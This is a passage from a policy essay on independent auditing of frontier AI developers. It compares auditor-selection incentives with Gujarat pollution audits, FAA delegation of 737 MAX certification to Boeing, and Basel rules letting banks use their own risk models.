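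The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, but it can also use confidentiality as a pretext to punish candour. METR had published a detailed report on the break-in in late August, so the dispute did not stop those findings from coming out.

The dismissals could weaken future audits even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may decide it's safest to tell evaluators as little as possible. The researchers said they feared the dismissals had already discouraged open discussion inside the company. OpenAI could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing, before evaluators arrive, what employees may tell them and who decides in doubtful cases. A law could go further and protect employees who answer an auditor's questions.

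### Regulatory markets

Voluntary contracts leave the developer free to refuse an audit. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more formal arrangement called regulatory markets. The government would set safety outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete for their business. If a regulator failed to achieve the outcomes, the government could take away its licence.

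AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the related idea of independent verification organisations. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argued for a version he called private governance, and the nonprofit Fathom turned it into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary scheme in which developers that pass get a mark of trust and a clearer legal position. Companies can accept this more easily than Hadfield and Clark's scheme, but a developer with something to hide can stay out.

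American legislators have adopted parts of these ideas in different combinations:

| Law or bill | Status | Who selects and pays the auditor | Who licenses the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | No audit required | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | The developer | No licence in the audit clause |
| California SB 813 | Failed in 2026 | The developer | The state attorney general |
| Connecticut pilot | Law | The developer | The state consumer-protection department |
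| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | The developer | The federal government |

SB 53 makes developers publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly audit of whether large developers comply with its requirements. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom argues that verifiers should test the product itself, as in a car crash test, as well as check whether the company kept its word. Developers in Illinois write their own frameworks, so a company could pass the audit by promising little and doing what it promised.

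SB 813 and the Connecticut pilot use legal protection to attract developers. SB 813 would have protected a developer from some lawsuits if it met standards set by an accredited private body. Connecticut can approve up to five verifiers, and their certificates will help a developer in court without protecting it completely. The FRONTIER Act would instead require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers.

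Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress. The bill would let evaluators work without a licence, The Next Web reported in October 2026.

### The bills in the light of Gujarat

In every scheme in the table that involves an auditor, the developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, as factories did under the old Gujarat system. Most of the schemes rely on licensing to keep auditors honest. Gujarat also licensed its auditors, made them renew their certificates and limited how long they could serve one factory, but the auditors still misreported 29% of readings.

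An AI auditor could face more pressure than a Gujarat audit firm, which might have dozens of small clients. There are only a few frontier developers, so losing one could cost an auditor much of its income. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing it and $27 million from advising it. A certificate that helps in court would also be worth more to a developer than an ordinary audit report, so the developer would have more reason to look for a lenient verifier.

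There are also reasons to expect better behaviour from AI evaluators. Many are nonprofits, and METR and Apollo would lose much of their influence if people stopped trusting their results. Once a company releases a model, academics and rival evaluators can test it and may notice what an auditor missed. But they can't easily check claims about security or about models the company uses only internally. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

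### Three ways to change the incentive

A clearinghouse comes closest to copying the Gujarat trial. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and assign an auditor to each job. Developers would still pay, but they could no longer reward a particular auditor for a favourable report.

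The proposal's main weakness is that its fee scheme is optional. In Gujarat, audits were mandatory and factories that didn't file them risked closure, yet about three in ten factories in the trial filed no audit in a given year. Participation in an optional scheme could easily be lower, and the developers with the most to hide would have the most reason to stay out. Congress could fix this by making participation compulsory for the largest developers.

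The small number of AI evaluators is harder to fix. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all trained to do much the same work. AI evaluators specialise: SecureBio, for instance, works on biological risks and Apollo on deception. A clearinghouse might find only one or two biology auditors, so random assignment would often select the one the developer would have hired anyway. Random assignment would still help, because the developer could not threaten to take its business elsewhere.

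Compulsory liability insurance would change the incentive differently. AI Frontiers argues that an insurer has a reason to find out how dangerous a model is because its own capital is at stake. A developer might still shop around for an insurer that asks few questions, but that insurer would have to pay if the model did damage. This resembles the accuracy bonus in Gujarat, except that the insurer would learn of its mistake from an accident, possibly years later, instead of from a second measurement within a couple of weeks.

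Insurance also works best for losses that are common enough to price and small enough to pay. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurers excluding AI from their policies, partly because they lack data on how often it causes losses and how large the losses are. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents and a federal backstop, similar to the American scheme for nuclear accidents, for catastrophes too large for private insurers.

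The backstop might persuade insurers to offer cover, but it would weaken their reason to investigate the worst risks, because taxpayers would bear much of the loss. Even without a backstop, an insurer can't lose more than it owns, so a disaster with claims ten times its assets costs its shareholders no more than one that just bankrupts it. Compulsory insurance therefore seems more useful against fraud, faulty software and moderate cyberattacks than against an engineered pandemic.

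Under public licensing, the developer is still the auditor's client, but the government has power over the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the body that oversees the auditing of American companies' accounts. Inspections by that body haven't ended poor auditing. Brundage and colleagues concede that its inspectors have repeatedly found lax work and box-ticking among financial auditors.

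Licensing would be stronger if the regulator repeated some of the auditors' tests, as Gujarat shows. The regulator there could already strike off dishonest auditors, but it had little chance of catching them until someone began to repeat their measurements. An AI regulator could choose a fraction of audits at random, without telling the auditors in advance, and rerun the tests. It would need the same version of the model, the same settings and enough staff to interpret any difference. It would also have to decide how large a gap is suspicious, because honest testers can get different scores, as CAISI did when it ran the same cyber test on GLM-5.2 twice.

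A public body that checked one audit in five would need far fewer people than one that tested every model itself, but those people would need the same skills. AISI probably has those skills now. CAISI has them in some areas, but would need more money to check audits regularly on top of its existing work.

The three remedies can also work together. A clearinghouse could assign the auditors, a public institute could repeat some of their tests, and insurers could use the results to set premiums. The trial's evidence is strongest for combining assignment with repeat tests, and only indirect for insurance. The old system's failure suggests that licences alone are not enough.

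### Whether private verifiers would know more than an agency

Supporters of private verification can reasonably reply that the Gujarat trial dealt with dishonesty among auditors who knew how to measure pollution. In AI, even an honest tester may fail to find a dangerous ability, so an agency with weak staff and no conflict of interest could do worse than a skilled private auditor who has one.

According to AI Frontiers' summary of the argument for private auditing, agencies understand frontier models less well than developers do, and rules they fix in advance soon become outdated. Private verifiers work closer to the technology, and competition pushes them to improve their methods. Brundage and colleagues add that most governments have trouble recruiting and keeping the necessary experts. They also think private auditing would keep any single institution from gaining too much power over AI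 oversight. The White House removed CAISI's director after four days, which makes that concern easier to understand.

METR's work at Anthropic supports the point that closeness to a company helps an auditor. Some of the weaknesses METR found would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. But METR learned about the infrastructure because Anthropic gave a METR researcher access, and a government inspector with the same access could have learned about it too. Public inspectors already work inside American nuclear plants and the largest American banks.

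Private evaluators don't always have more expertise, either. Brundage and colleagues put AISI's technical staff at more than 100 and its annual funding at £66 million, which makes it much larger than METR or Apollo. The argument that private evaluators have more expertise is stronger in the United States, where CAISI is small, and in countries that have no testing institute.

Competition improves whatever the customer is paying for. Gujarat's auditors competed so hard that their fees fell too low to cover the cost of the measurements. If developers choose their verifiers, a verifier can win business with better tests, but also with lower fees, faster work or easier passes. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark would have the government withdraw the licences of verifiers that failed to deliver safety. This could work for frequent harms, such as fraud, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless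 verifier might keep a perfect record for years.

The case for using private experts is therefore strongest when someone other than the developer chooses them. Governments could use the skills of METR, Apollo and SecureBio without letting developers decide which of them to hire.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act with a comparison to aviation, arguing that if Boeing found a structural problem while testing an aircraft, it would not decide alone whether the plane was ready to fly. But the American aviation regulator lets Boeing's own employees make many of the safety findings on the agency's behalf, so the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds.

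## The FAA's delegation of aircraft certification to Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has used private individuals to help certify aircraft since the 1920s. Under its current system for companies, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA authorises a manufacturer to form a unit of its own employees, who inspect parts, witness tests and decide on the agency's behalf whether a design meets the rules. Boeing has had such a unit since 2009, according to the ODA Expert Panel's February 2024 review, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. Boeing pays the unit's members, and the FAA supervises the unit.

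Delegation lets the FAA certify aircraft with far fewer staff of its own. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), written by five experts the transportation secretary appointed to review aircraft certification, counts about 7,500 private designees and 1,340 people in the FAA's own certification service. Boeing's unit alone had 1,399 members, 1,004 in engineering and 395 in manufacturing. The committee also says that designees work with new technology every day, while engineers who move to the FAA gradually lose touch with it. Supporters of private AI verification make much the same argument.

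In every project, the manufacturer must show that its aircraft complies with the rules, and the FAA must find that it does. The FAA decides, according to risk, whether to make each finding itself or delegate it to the company's unit, and it can revise these choices as the project goes on. It cannot delegate some decisions, including exemptions, special conditions for unusual designs and the approval of unproven technology.

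The FAA insists that it has never let companies certify their own aircraft. That is true in law, but in practice it is true only if the agency knows enough to keep the right decisions for itself. Much of what it knows about a new design comes from the manufacturer. It also watches individual designees less closely than it used to; the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) describes a shift from supervising particular engineers' work to overseeing the company's system as a whole.

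### Approving a design and checking each aircraft

An airliner needs several approvals before it can carry passengers. A type certificate approves the design. A production certificate approves the manufacturer's factory and quality controls. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is in a safe condition. Boeing's unit can work on all three certificates.

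Approving a design and issuing an airworthiness certificate require different skills. Engineers who approve a design have to imagine what could go wrong with something that may never have flown. A designee who issues an airworthiness certificate inspects a finished aircraft, reviews its records and compares both with a design that the FAA has already approved. The designee has no reason to reconsider whether that design is safe, even when it is unsafe, as the Boeing 737 MAX's was.

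### How MCAS got through certification

In January 2012, Boeing applied to certify the MAX as a new version of an aircraft the FAA had first approved in 1967. The FAA agreed that the MAX needed only an amended type certificate, so the review could focus on Boeing's changes and what they affected.

One change was flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing originally wanted it for certain high-speed turns that airline pilots would rarely if ever make.

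Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. Southwest Airlines, a major customer, wanted its 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. At an internal meeting in June 2013, Boeing officials decided to present MCAS as a modification of an existing system so that the FAA would not require more training, according to The Columbian's report on a 2020 investigation by the Transportation Department's inspector general. In early meetings with the FAA, Boeing described MCAS only briefly.

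Flight tests then showed that the MAX handled unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover those conditions and greatly increased its power to push the nose down. The FAA's test pilots knew about these changes, but its safety engineers did not. One engineer recommended handing oversight of the system to Boeing without knowing how powerful it had become. The FAA official who let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight manual also believed that it still worked as first designed.

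Boeing kept two important analyses to itself. One classed failure of the sensor as potentially catastrophic but extremely unlikely. The other, from 2016, found that a false activation of MCAS could be catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to react. Boeing assumed pilots would react within four seconds.

The four seconds came from the FAA's own guidance, which allowed one second to recognise a fault and three to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it 1.08 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international team of specialists, found no studies to support the guidance. The three-second figure went back decades, to a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly. It also suited test pilots, who know which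 fault is coming, better than airline pilots. Boeing had therefore reached a convenient answer using a poor measuring tool that the FAA had supplied.

Meanwhile, the FAA delegated more of the work to Boeing. According to The Columbian, Boeing was responsible for 28 of 87 certification plans in late 2013 and 79 of 91 three years later. By March 2017, Boeing was responsible for all 91. The special committee gives a starting figure of 35 of 93 but describes the same trend. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents, then delegated those as well.

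The FAA certified the MAX on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing all 157. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how a faulty sensor set off the MCAS software both times. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the first flight and four times on the second. The aircraft had two sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the repaired aircraft, the first two safety issues it listed were the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated nose-down commands.

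The FAA made its first detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash. According to Gates (2021) in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, the draft concluded that nobody reading Boeing's safety assessment could have fully understood how the system worked. Managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed, and they never finished it.

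### Where the reviewers disagreed

The inspector general's office, DOT OIG (2020), first published a timeline without recommendations. It followed this in February 2021 with an audit that made 14. By 2024, the main reviews had reached quite different conclusions about delegation:

| Review | Who carried it out | Main evidence | View of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019 | 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, under an outside chair | Briefings and Boeing's certification documents | Not unsafe in itself, but the FAA was too little involved with MCAS |
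| Special committee, 2020 | Five aviation experts | Interviews and briefings | Appropriate and effective |
| House Transportation Committee, 2020 | Democratic staff | About 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews | Oversight was grossly insufficient |
| DOT OIG, 2021 | Government auditors | Audit of the FAA | Boeing's designees are not independent enough |
| Senate Commerce Committee, 2021 | Democratic staff | Seven whistleblowers | ODA has eroded strong oversight |
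| ODA Expert Panel, 2024 | 24 experts from government, industry, unions and universities | Over 250 interviews, seven surveys and 4,000 pages of Boeing documents | Boeing's reforms have helped but still allow retaliation |

The reviewers disagreed partly because they had different aims. The special committee described its approach as collaborative and said its job was not to find fault. It did not investigate the crashes or evaluate the aircraft's technology. It concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the certification process, and that the FAA had acted appropriately in deciding which work to keep for itself. DOT OIG agreed that they had followed the process but concluded that it had serious gaps. The House staff argued that if an aircraft can comply with the rules and still crash twice in five months, the regulatory system needs repair. The House staff's reading is more convincing,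 because following a procedure is not evidence that it works.

The special committee's best evidence was the safety record. Between 1996 and 2019, the American air carrier fatality rate fell from 80.9 to 0.6 per 100 million passengers boarded, and the FAA delegated work throughout. This makes it hard to argue that delegation is generally dangerous. But the figures are weaker evidence about the present system, which Boeing adopted only in 2009. The Senate staff point out that the FAA certified the 787 and the 737 MAX under this system and later had to ground both. The American figures also exclude the two MAX crashes, because both airlines were foreign.

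The reviewers also disagreed about whether a new type certificate, instead of an amended one, would have made the MAX safer. The special committee asked people across the industry and the FAA, and reported that the experts all said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate committee that this was "utterly incorrect", because the amended certificate had spared Boeing some modern requirements, including rules on how the aircraft alerts its crew. The House staff thought a new certificate might have led engineers to examine how MCAS interacted with the rest of the aircraft. The disagreement was narrower than it looked, because even the special committee wanted more analysis of how separate changes combine.

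### Pressure on Boeing's designees

Boeing's designees have a conflict of interest because they act for the FAA while Boeing decides their pay and promotion. The inspector general surveyed them in 2015, during the certification of the MAX, and many said they felt undue pressure from managers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of such pressure, and noted that the FAA's interviews at Boeing had led to a formal finding about it. Gates describes cases from the 2021 audit in which managers wanted a quick finding of compliance "without sufficient time to perform a review".

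Some designees also had two incompatible jobs. The 2021 audit recommended that the FAA look into conflicts of interest among Boeing engineers who decided the details of a design and also judged for the FAA whether it complied. Richard Kucera, an engineer at GE Aviation, described a similar conflict to the Senate committee, saying he had to test engines on the FAA's behalf and also prepare them to pass.

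Designees could not easily take concerns to the FAA. Boeing's procedures required them to try to settle a problem within their unit first. They could contact the FAA directly about certain technical questions, but then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation.

The penalties were small relative to Boeing's profits. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* describes a $1.21 million settlement of two cases of alleged pressure on designees or interference with their work. House staff put Boeing's 2018 gross profit at nearly $20 billion.

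In 2022 the FAA began to require companies to investigate every allegation of interference and report the results. It also gave designees a clear right to speak to its certification officials at any time. Boeing reorganised its unit's management, and the ODA Expert Panel found that this had reduced opportunities for retaliation. But Boeing could still punish a designee through salary decisions or through the rankings that determine who is temporarily laid off.

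The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepts all 53 recommendations, of which 44 are for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The panel's assignment was to examine Boeing's safety culture and its fitness to hold delegated powers, so the small number of recommendations for the FAA doesn't mean that the agency's own weaknesses were minor.

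### What the FAA did not understand

Protecting designees from their managers would probably not have been enough to stop MCAS, because the FAA's engineers had never seen a full description of it. The international team found that the agency was "not completely unaware of MCAS". But Boeing had spread the information over many documents and given it to separate groups within the FAA. The agency received a summary of the hazard assessment without the detailed analysis, and too late to influence the design.

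The team believed that a fully informed FAA would probably have demanded a separate technical paper on MCAS, because the software used the stabiliser in a new way. Writing that paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface that pilots use to raise and lower the nose. The team made this judgement in hindsight, but it consisted of certification specialists who had examined Boeing's documents.

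The FAA also had few people to do such work. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while Boeing's unit had about 1,500, or roughly 60 designees for each FAA engineer. (The inspector general counted 47 FAA staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers.) Many designees do routine work that needs little supervision, so the ratio overstates the problem. But the FAA had assigned only two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new engineers with little experience of certification.

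The same FAA engineers supervised Boeing's unit and made the findings that the FAA had kept for itself. Delegating a finding reduced their workload, so an overworked office had a reason to delegate that was unrelated to risk. The international team recommended that the FAA hire enough experienced engineers that a shortage would never determine which findings it kept.

A larger staff might still have examined the wrong changes to the aircraft, because the FAA relied on Boeing to identify the significant ones. Boeing listed twelve and put MCAS under the general heading of system revisions, so the FAA did not concentrate on it. Boeing's commercial interest in avoiding pilot training thus influenced what the regulator examined, and could have done so even if every designee had been honest. The House staff call the FAA's failure regulatory capture. In Von Knebel's terms, it was largely information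 capture, because the FAA judged the aircraft from information that Boeing had selected.

A regulator that runs its own tests can still miss a danger if those tests leave out the situation that matters, as the FAA's tests of the MAX did. FAA pilots flew the plane with MCAS working normally and with MCAS inoperative, but the rules did not require anyone to test how the system behaved when a mechanical failure and a human error occurred together. In the crashes, a sensor failed and the crews had to work out what was wrong amid confusing warnings.

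Running the test doesn't guarantee a regulator's independence, either. Before the FAA let the MAX fly again, it used simulator tests to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. An earlier investigation by the Senate Commerce Committee, under its Republican chairman Roger Wicker, concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

### The 2020 reform law

Claims Journal (2020) reported that Wicker and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, introduced a certification bill in June 2020. That December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms.

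Several of the law's provisions address the conflict of interest. The FAA must individually approve each member of a company's unit and assign its own safety advisers to supervise the members and talk to them directly. The law also gives whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, and lets the FAA impose larger fines on companies that pressure designees. It created the expert panel that reported in 2024.

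Other provisions required the FAA to review whether it had enough engineers with the right skills, and to work with other countries on new rules requiring manufacturers that seek amended certificates to analyse the combined effect of their changes on the whole aircraft and its crew. Manufacturers must also adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the company.

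The provision most relevant to the MCAS case bars the FAA from delegating findings about a safety-critical design feature until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about how people will respond to that feature. Under this rule, the FAA would have had to examine the four-second assumption before delegating findings about MCAS to Boeing. But the rule works only if the agency realises that a feature is safety-critical, so it still needs candid manufacturers and engineers who can tell when something is missing.

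The FAA was slow to carry out the law. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the agency missed the September 2021 deadline for the staffing review. By that December it had not published a proposed rule on safety management systems, although the law had given it 30 days to start work on one. DOT OIG's 2021 audit also recommended changing the rules for amended certificates, and DOT OIG still lists that recommendation as one of two from the audit that remain open.

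### Eight months of alternating weeks

The FAA had also taken some routine work away from Boeing. In 2019, after the crashes, it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of problems with production quality. From then on, FAA inspectors did the final check on every new aircraft of both types.

On 29 September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft again, with Boeing and the agency alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, look for trends in quality and check that employees could report problems without fear.

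Alternating the weeks also allowed a comparison between Boeing's inspectors and the FAA's. If Boeing's had been more lenient, they would presumably have recorded fewer faults. This was fairer than comparing one year with the next, because a gradual change in the factory's quality would affect both sides about equally.

On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that it and Boeing had made "comparable production quality findings" over the previous eight months. The agency restored Boeing's authority to issue certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July. It kept the right to inspect and audit production, and said its inspectors would spend more time looking for risks earlier in the manufacturing process.

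This is useful evidence, but it's weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, where independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements. The FAA's announcement doesn't describe any aircraft being inspected by both sides. It also doesn't give the number of aircraft or faults, or define "comparable". Everyone knew which side was responsible each week, and Boeing's inspectors knew that their company's authority depended on the result. They may become less careful now that Boeing has that authority back.

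The two sides may also agree while both overlook the same fault. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, even though the FAA was issuing every MAX certificate itself. Inspectors can't easily check work that other parts cover by the end of production, which supports the FAA's decision to move its people to earlier stages of assembly.

### Routine checks and new judgements

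Even with these limits, the comparison gives a regulator some reason to delegate routine conformity checks. The approved design sets a fixed standard for what the inspector should find. Inspectors repeat the checks on one aircraft after another, so the regulator has many chances to notice a lenient group. The regulator can take the work back for a week, or inspect a random sample, without stopping production. If it finds a problem, it can withdraw the authority, as the FAA did in 2019 and 2022.

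The comparison is little evidence on whether Boeing should judge new designs. Even perfect conformity inspections would have correctly passed an aircraft with the dangerous MCAS software, because it matched the design that the FAA had approved.

Judgements about new designs are also much harder to compare. Engineers approve a system like MCAS once, so the FAA has no later batch to judge for comparison. The standard may be wrong, as the four-second assumption was. A mistake may also take years to come to light. The FAA certified the MAX 19 months before the first crash. A manufacturer could therefore have an excellent record on finished aircraft while its engineers were making a serious mistake about the next design.

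An AI regulator could divide its work in a similar way. A developer's staff could confirm that the model on sale is the version that was tested, with the same safeguards on, or rerun a fixed set of questions after a minor update. The regulator would have more reason to decide for itself which new abilities are dangerous, what to test for and how bad a result must be to require action.

An AI regulator should also decide for itself when an update is minor. Developers release new versions of their models every few months, and each has a commercial reason to describe a new version as a small change that needs little testing. The FAA left a similar decision largely to Boeing. To avoid the same mistake, the regulator could run a short set of its own tests on every new version and demand a full evaluation if the results differed much from the previous version's. These tests would not catch every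 new danger, but the regulator would not depend entirely on the developer's description of what had changed.

A regulator could test whether a company can judge new designs by having its own engineers assess some of them before seeing the company's conclusions, then comparing the two lists of hazards. This is expensive because it requires a second team as capable as the company's, and with only one manufacturer it yields few comparisons. Bank supervisors, who let large banks use their own risk models, can instead give many banks the same problem and compare the answers.

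## Bank capital rules that use the banks' own risk models

Since Basel II, international rules that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision agreed in 2004, bank supervisors have let large banks use their own measurements of credit risk to help determine how much capital they must have. Capital is shareholders' money, including profits the bank has kept, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. It usually costs a bank more than borrowed money, so the bank gains from any measurement that lets it operate with less capital.

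Under the committee's first rules, from 1988, a bank needed the same 8% of capital for a loan to almost any company, regardless of its credit risk. This rewarded banks for choosing riskier borrowers, who paid more interest. Basel II offered two replacements. The standardised approach sets fixed weights for broad types of loan, based partly on credit ratings. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, the bank measures much of the risk itself. The committee's current rules let a bank, with its supervisor's approval, estimate the probability that a borrower will default, the share of the loan it would then lose, and the amount the borrower would owe at that point.

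The committee fixed the formula that turns these estimates into required capital, so a bank can influence the requirement only through its estimates. The argument for letting the bank make them is that it knows its borrowers, having seen their accounts and watched them repay earlier loans, while a supervisor would have to start from the bank's files.

### What a lower estimate saves

Suppose two banks each lend €100 million to the same company for two and a half years. One puts the probability of default within a year at 0.5% and the other at 1%. Both expect to lose 45% of the loan if the company defaults.

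The formula calculates what share of similar borrowers would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. It then subtracts the ordinary default rate and multiplies the rest by the 45% loss. The ordinary rate is subtracted because banks are supposed to use interest and provisions to cover expected losses. Finally, the formula adds an amount for the loan's length, since a long loan can lose value even if the borrower never defaults.

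| | Estimate of 0.5% | Estimate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults in the very bad year | 9.8% | 14.0% |
| Loss beyond the expected loss | 4.2% | 5.9% |
| Capital required, after adjusting for length | 5.57% | 7.39% |
| Risk weight | 69.61% | 92.32% |
| Capital for the €100 million loan | €5.57 million | €7.39 million |

The risk weights are the Basel Committee's illustrative figures, which BIS publishes alongside the formula. A risk weight is the share of a loan that counts towards the bank's risk-weighted assets, and the basic capital requirement is 8% of that total. The more optimistic bank therefore needs €1.82 million less capital, a reduction of about a quarter, or could make a third more loans of this kind with the same capital. Real savings are larger because banks must also hold buffers above the 8%.

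A supervisor would struggle to tell from actual defaults which bank was right. If a bank has 100 such borrowers, each with a true 1% chance of defaulting in a given year, there is a 37% chance that none of them defaults that year, even if defaults are independent. Real companies tend to fail together in recessions, so a low estimate can look accurate for years and then turn out badly wrong for many borrowers at once.

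### How German banks' estimates compared with defaults

The best evidence that banks exploit this freedom comes from Germany, which introduced Basel II in 2007 and let banks choose between their own models and the standardised approach. Banks that chose models moved their loans over in stages, so for a time the same bank had some loans under each system. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses loan-level data from the central bank to compare the two groups of loans, and to compare the banks' estimates with what the borrowers actually did.

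In the working-paper version, Behn and colleagues reported that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' regulatory estimates. The error in the worked example, an estimate of 0.5% instead of 1%, is at the lower end of that range. Loans under the banks' models also defaulted more often than loans under the standardised approach, even though the banks' models gave them lower risk weights.

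The financial crisis alone probably does not explain why the banks' risk estimates were too low. It began soon after the change and would have made almost any forecast from 2007 look too optimistic by 2009, but the loans under the standardised approach went through the same crisis. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans under their models, which suggests that their loan officers recognised risks that the regulatory estimates left out. Underreporting was worse at banks that had more to gain from it. Large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones, which could less easily afford to build models.

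### How American banks rated the same borrowers

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, known as a syndicated loan, and each reports its own estimate of the borrower's risk. *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, by Plosser and Santos, compares these estimates. Because the banks were assessing the same borrower, differences between their customers couldn't explain differences in their estimates.

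Banks with less capital reported lower risk, even after the researchers allowed for some banks always being more optimistic than others. The link was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves more capital or is harder to challenge. An earlier version of the study, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), found that banks' default estimates could differ by as much as one percentage point across a whole portfolio.

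Low-capital banks' risk estimates explained the interest rates on the loans less well than other banks' estimates did, so they probably contained less information about risk. If these banks had little capital because they had good reason to think their loans were safe, their estimates should have been at least as informative as other banks'.

### Honest reasons to disagree

However, banks sometimes disagree for legitimate reasons. Firestone and Rezende's *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (2013) also found wide differences in nine large American banks' estimates for the same loans, but only a few banks set default probabilities systematically higher or lower than the rest. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links such differences partly to the banks' credit models and partly to their incentives and private information. A bank that handles a company's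 payments may notice trouble before the other lenders do, and its unusual estimate would then be the most accurate.

The Basel Committee's own 2013 review attributed up to three quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights to real differences in their assets, so different risk weights don't by themselves show that a bank is cheating. Differences in assets explain Plosser and Santos's findings less well, because they compared banks' estimates for the same borrowers. Private information can explain why two banks disagree about a borrower, but it doesn't easily explain why a bank becomes more optimistic as its capital falls.

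A supervisor who forced every bank to use the average estimate would therefore remove useful knowledge along with the bias. It is difficult to find the bias while keeping that knowledge.

### Model reviews and benchmarking

Supervisors can examine a model before they approve it and check later how it performed. The largest such effort was the European Central Bank's review of internal models, which ended in 2021 and included about 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The resulting corrections raised the risk-weighted assets under the models by about €275 billion, or 12%. Supervisors had already approved these models at least once, so the first approval had evidently not been enough. The central bank still concluded that the banks could keep using the models once they had fixed the faults.

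In a benchmarking exercise, supervisors ask many banks to estimate the risk of the same borrowers, then compare the estimates. The Basel Committee did this with 32 banks for its 2013 review. For outliers, the differences in estimates could move the capital ratio up to 2 percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark, although most banks were closer to it. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, runs a similar exercise every year.

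Benchmarking is much cheaper than rebuilding every bank's model, but it only finds banks that differ from their peers. If all the banks underestimate risk, as German banks did on average, the benchmark will also be too low. Supervisors also need to compare the estimates with actual defaults, which takes years and works badly for the safest borrowers because so few of them default.

An AI regulator could use this method by asking several developers to assess the same model, or the same set of recorded test runs, and comparing their judgements. The comparison would have the same weakness, because all the developers would gain from a lenient standard.

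### The 72.5% floor

The Basel Committee's last major correction, agreed in December 2017, limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. Under the output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of the total under the standardised approach. The floor applies without the supervisor having to prove that any particular estimate is wrong.

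The floor prevents extreme capital savings but allows moderate ones. The standardised risk weight for a company without a credit rating is normally 100%. If the optimistic bank held only loans to such companies, like the loan in the example, the floor would raise its risk weight from 69.61% to 72.5% and its capital from €5.57 million to €5.80 million. If the true default probability was 1%, the bank would still have avoided about seven eighths of the extra capital it should have held.

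In the EU, the floor took effect in 2025 at 50%, rose to 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2032, however, an EU bank can calculate the floor for an unrated company using a weight of 65% instead of 100% if it estimates the company's probability of default at 0.5% or less. That lowers the floor in the example to about 47%, where it has no effect. The floor is meant to limit how much a bank can gain from its own estimates, but it depends partly on one of those estimates.

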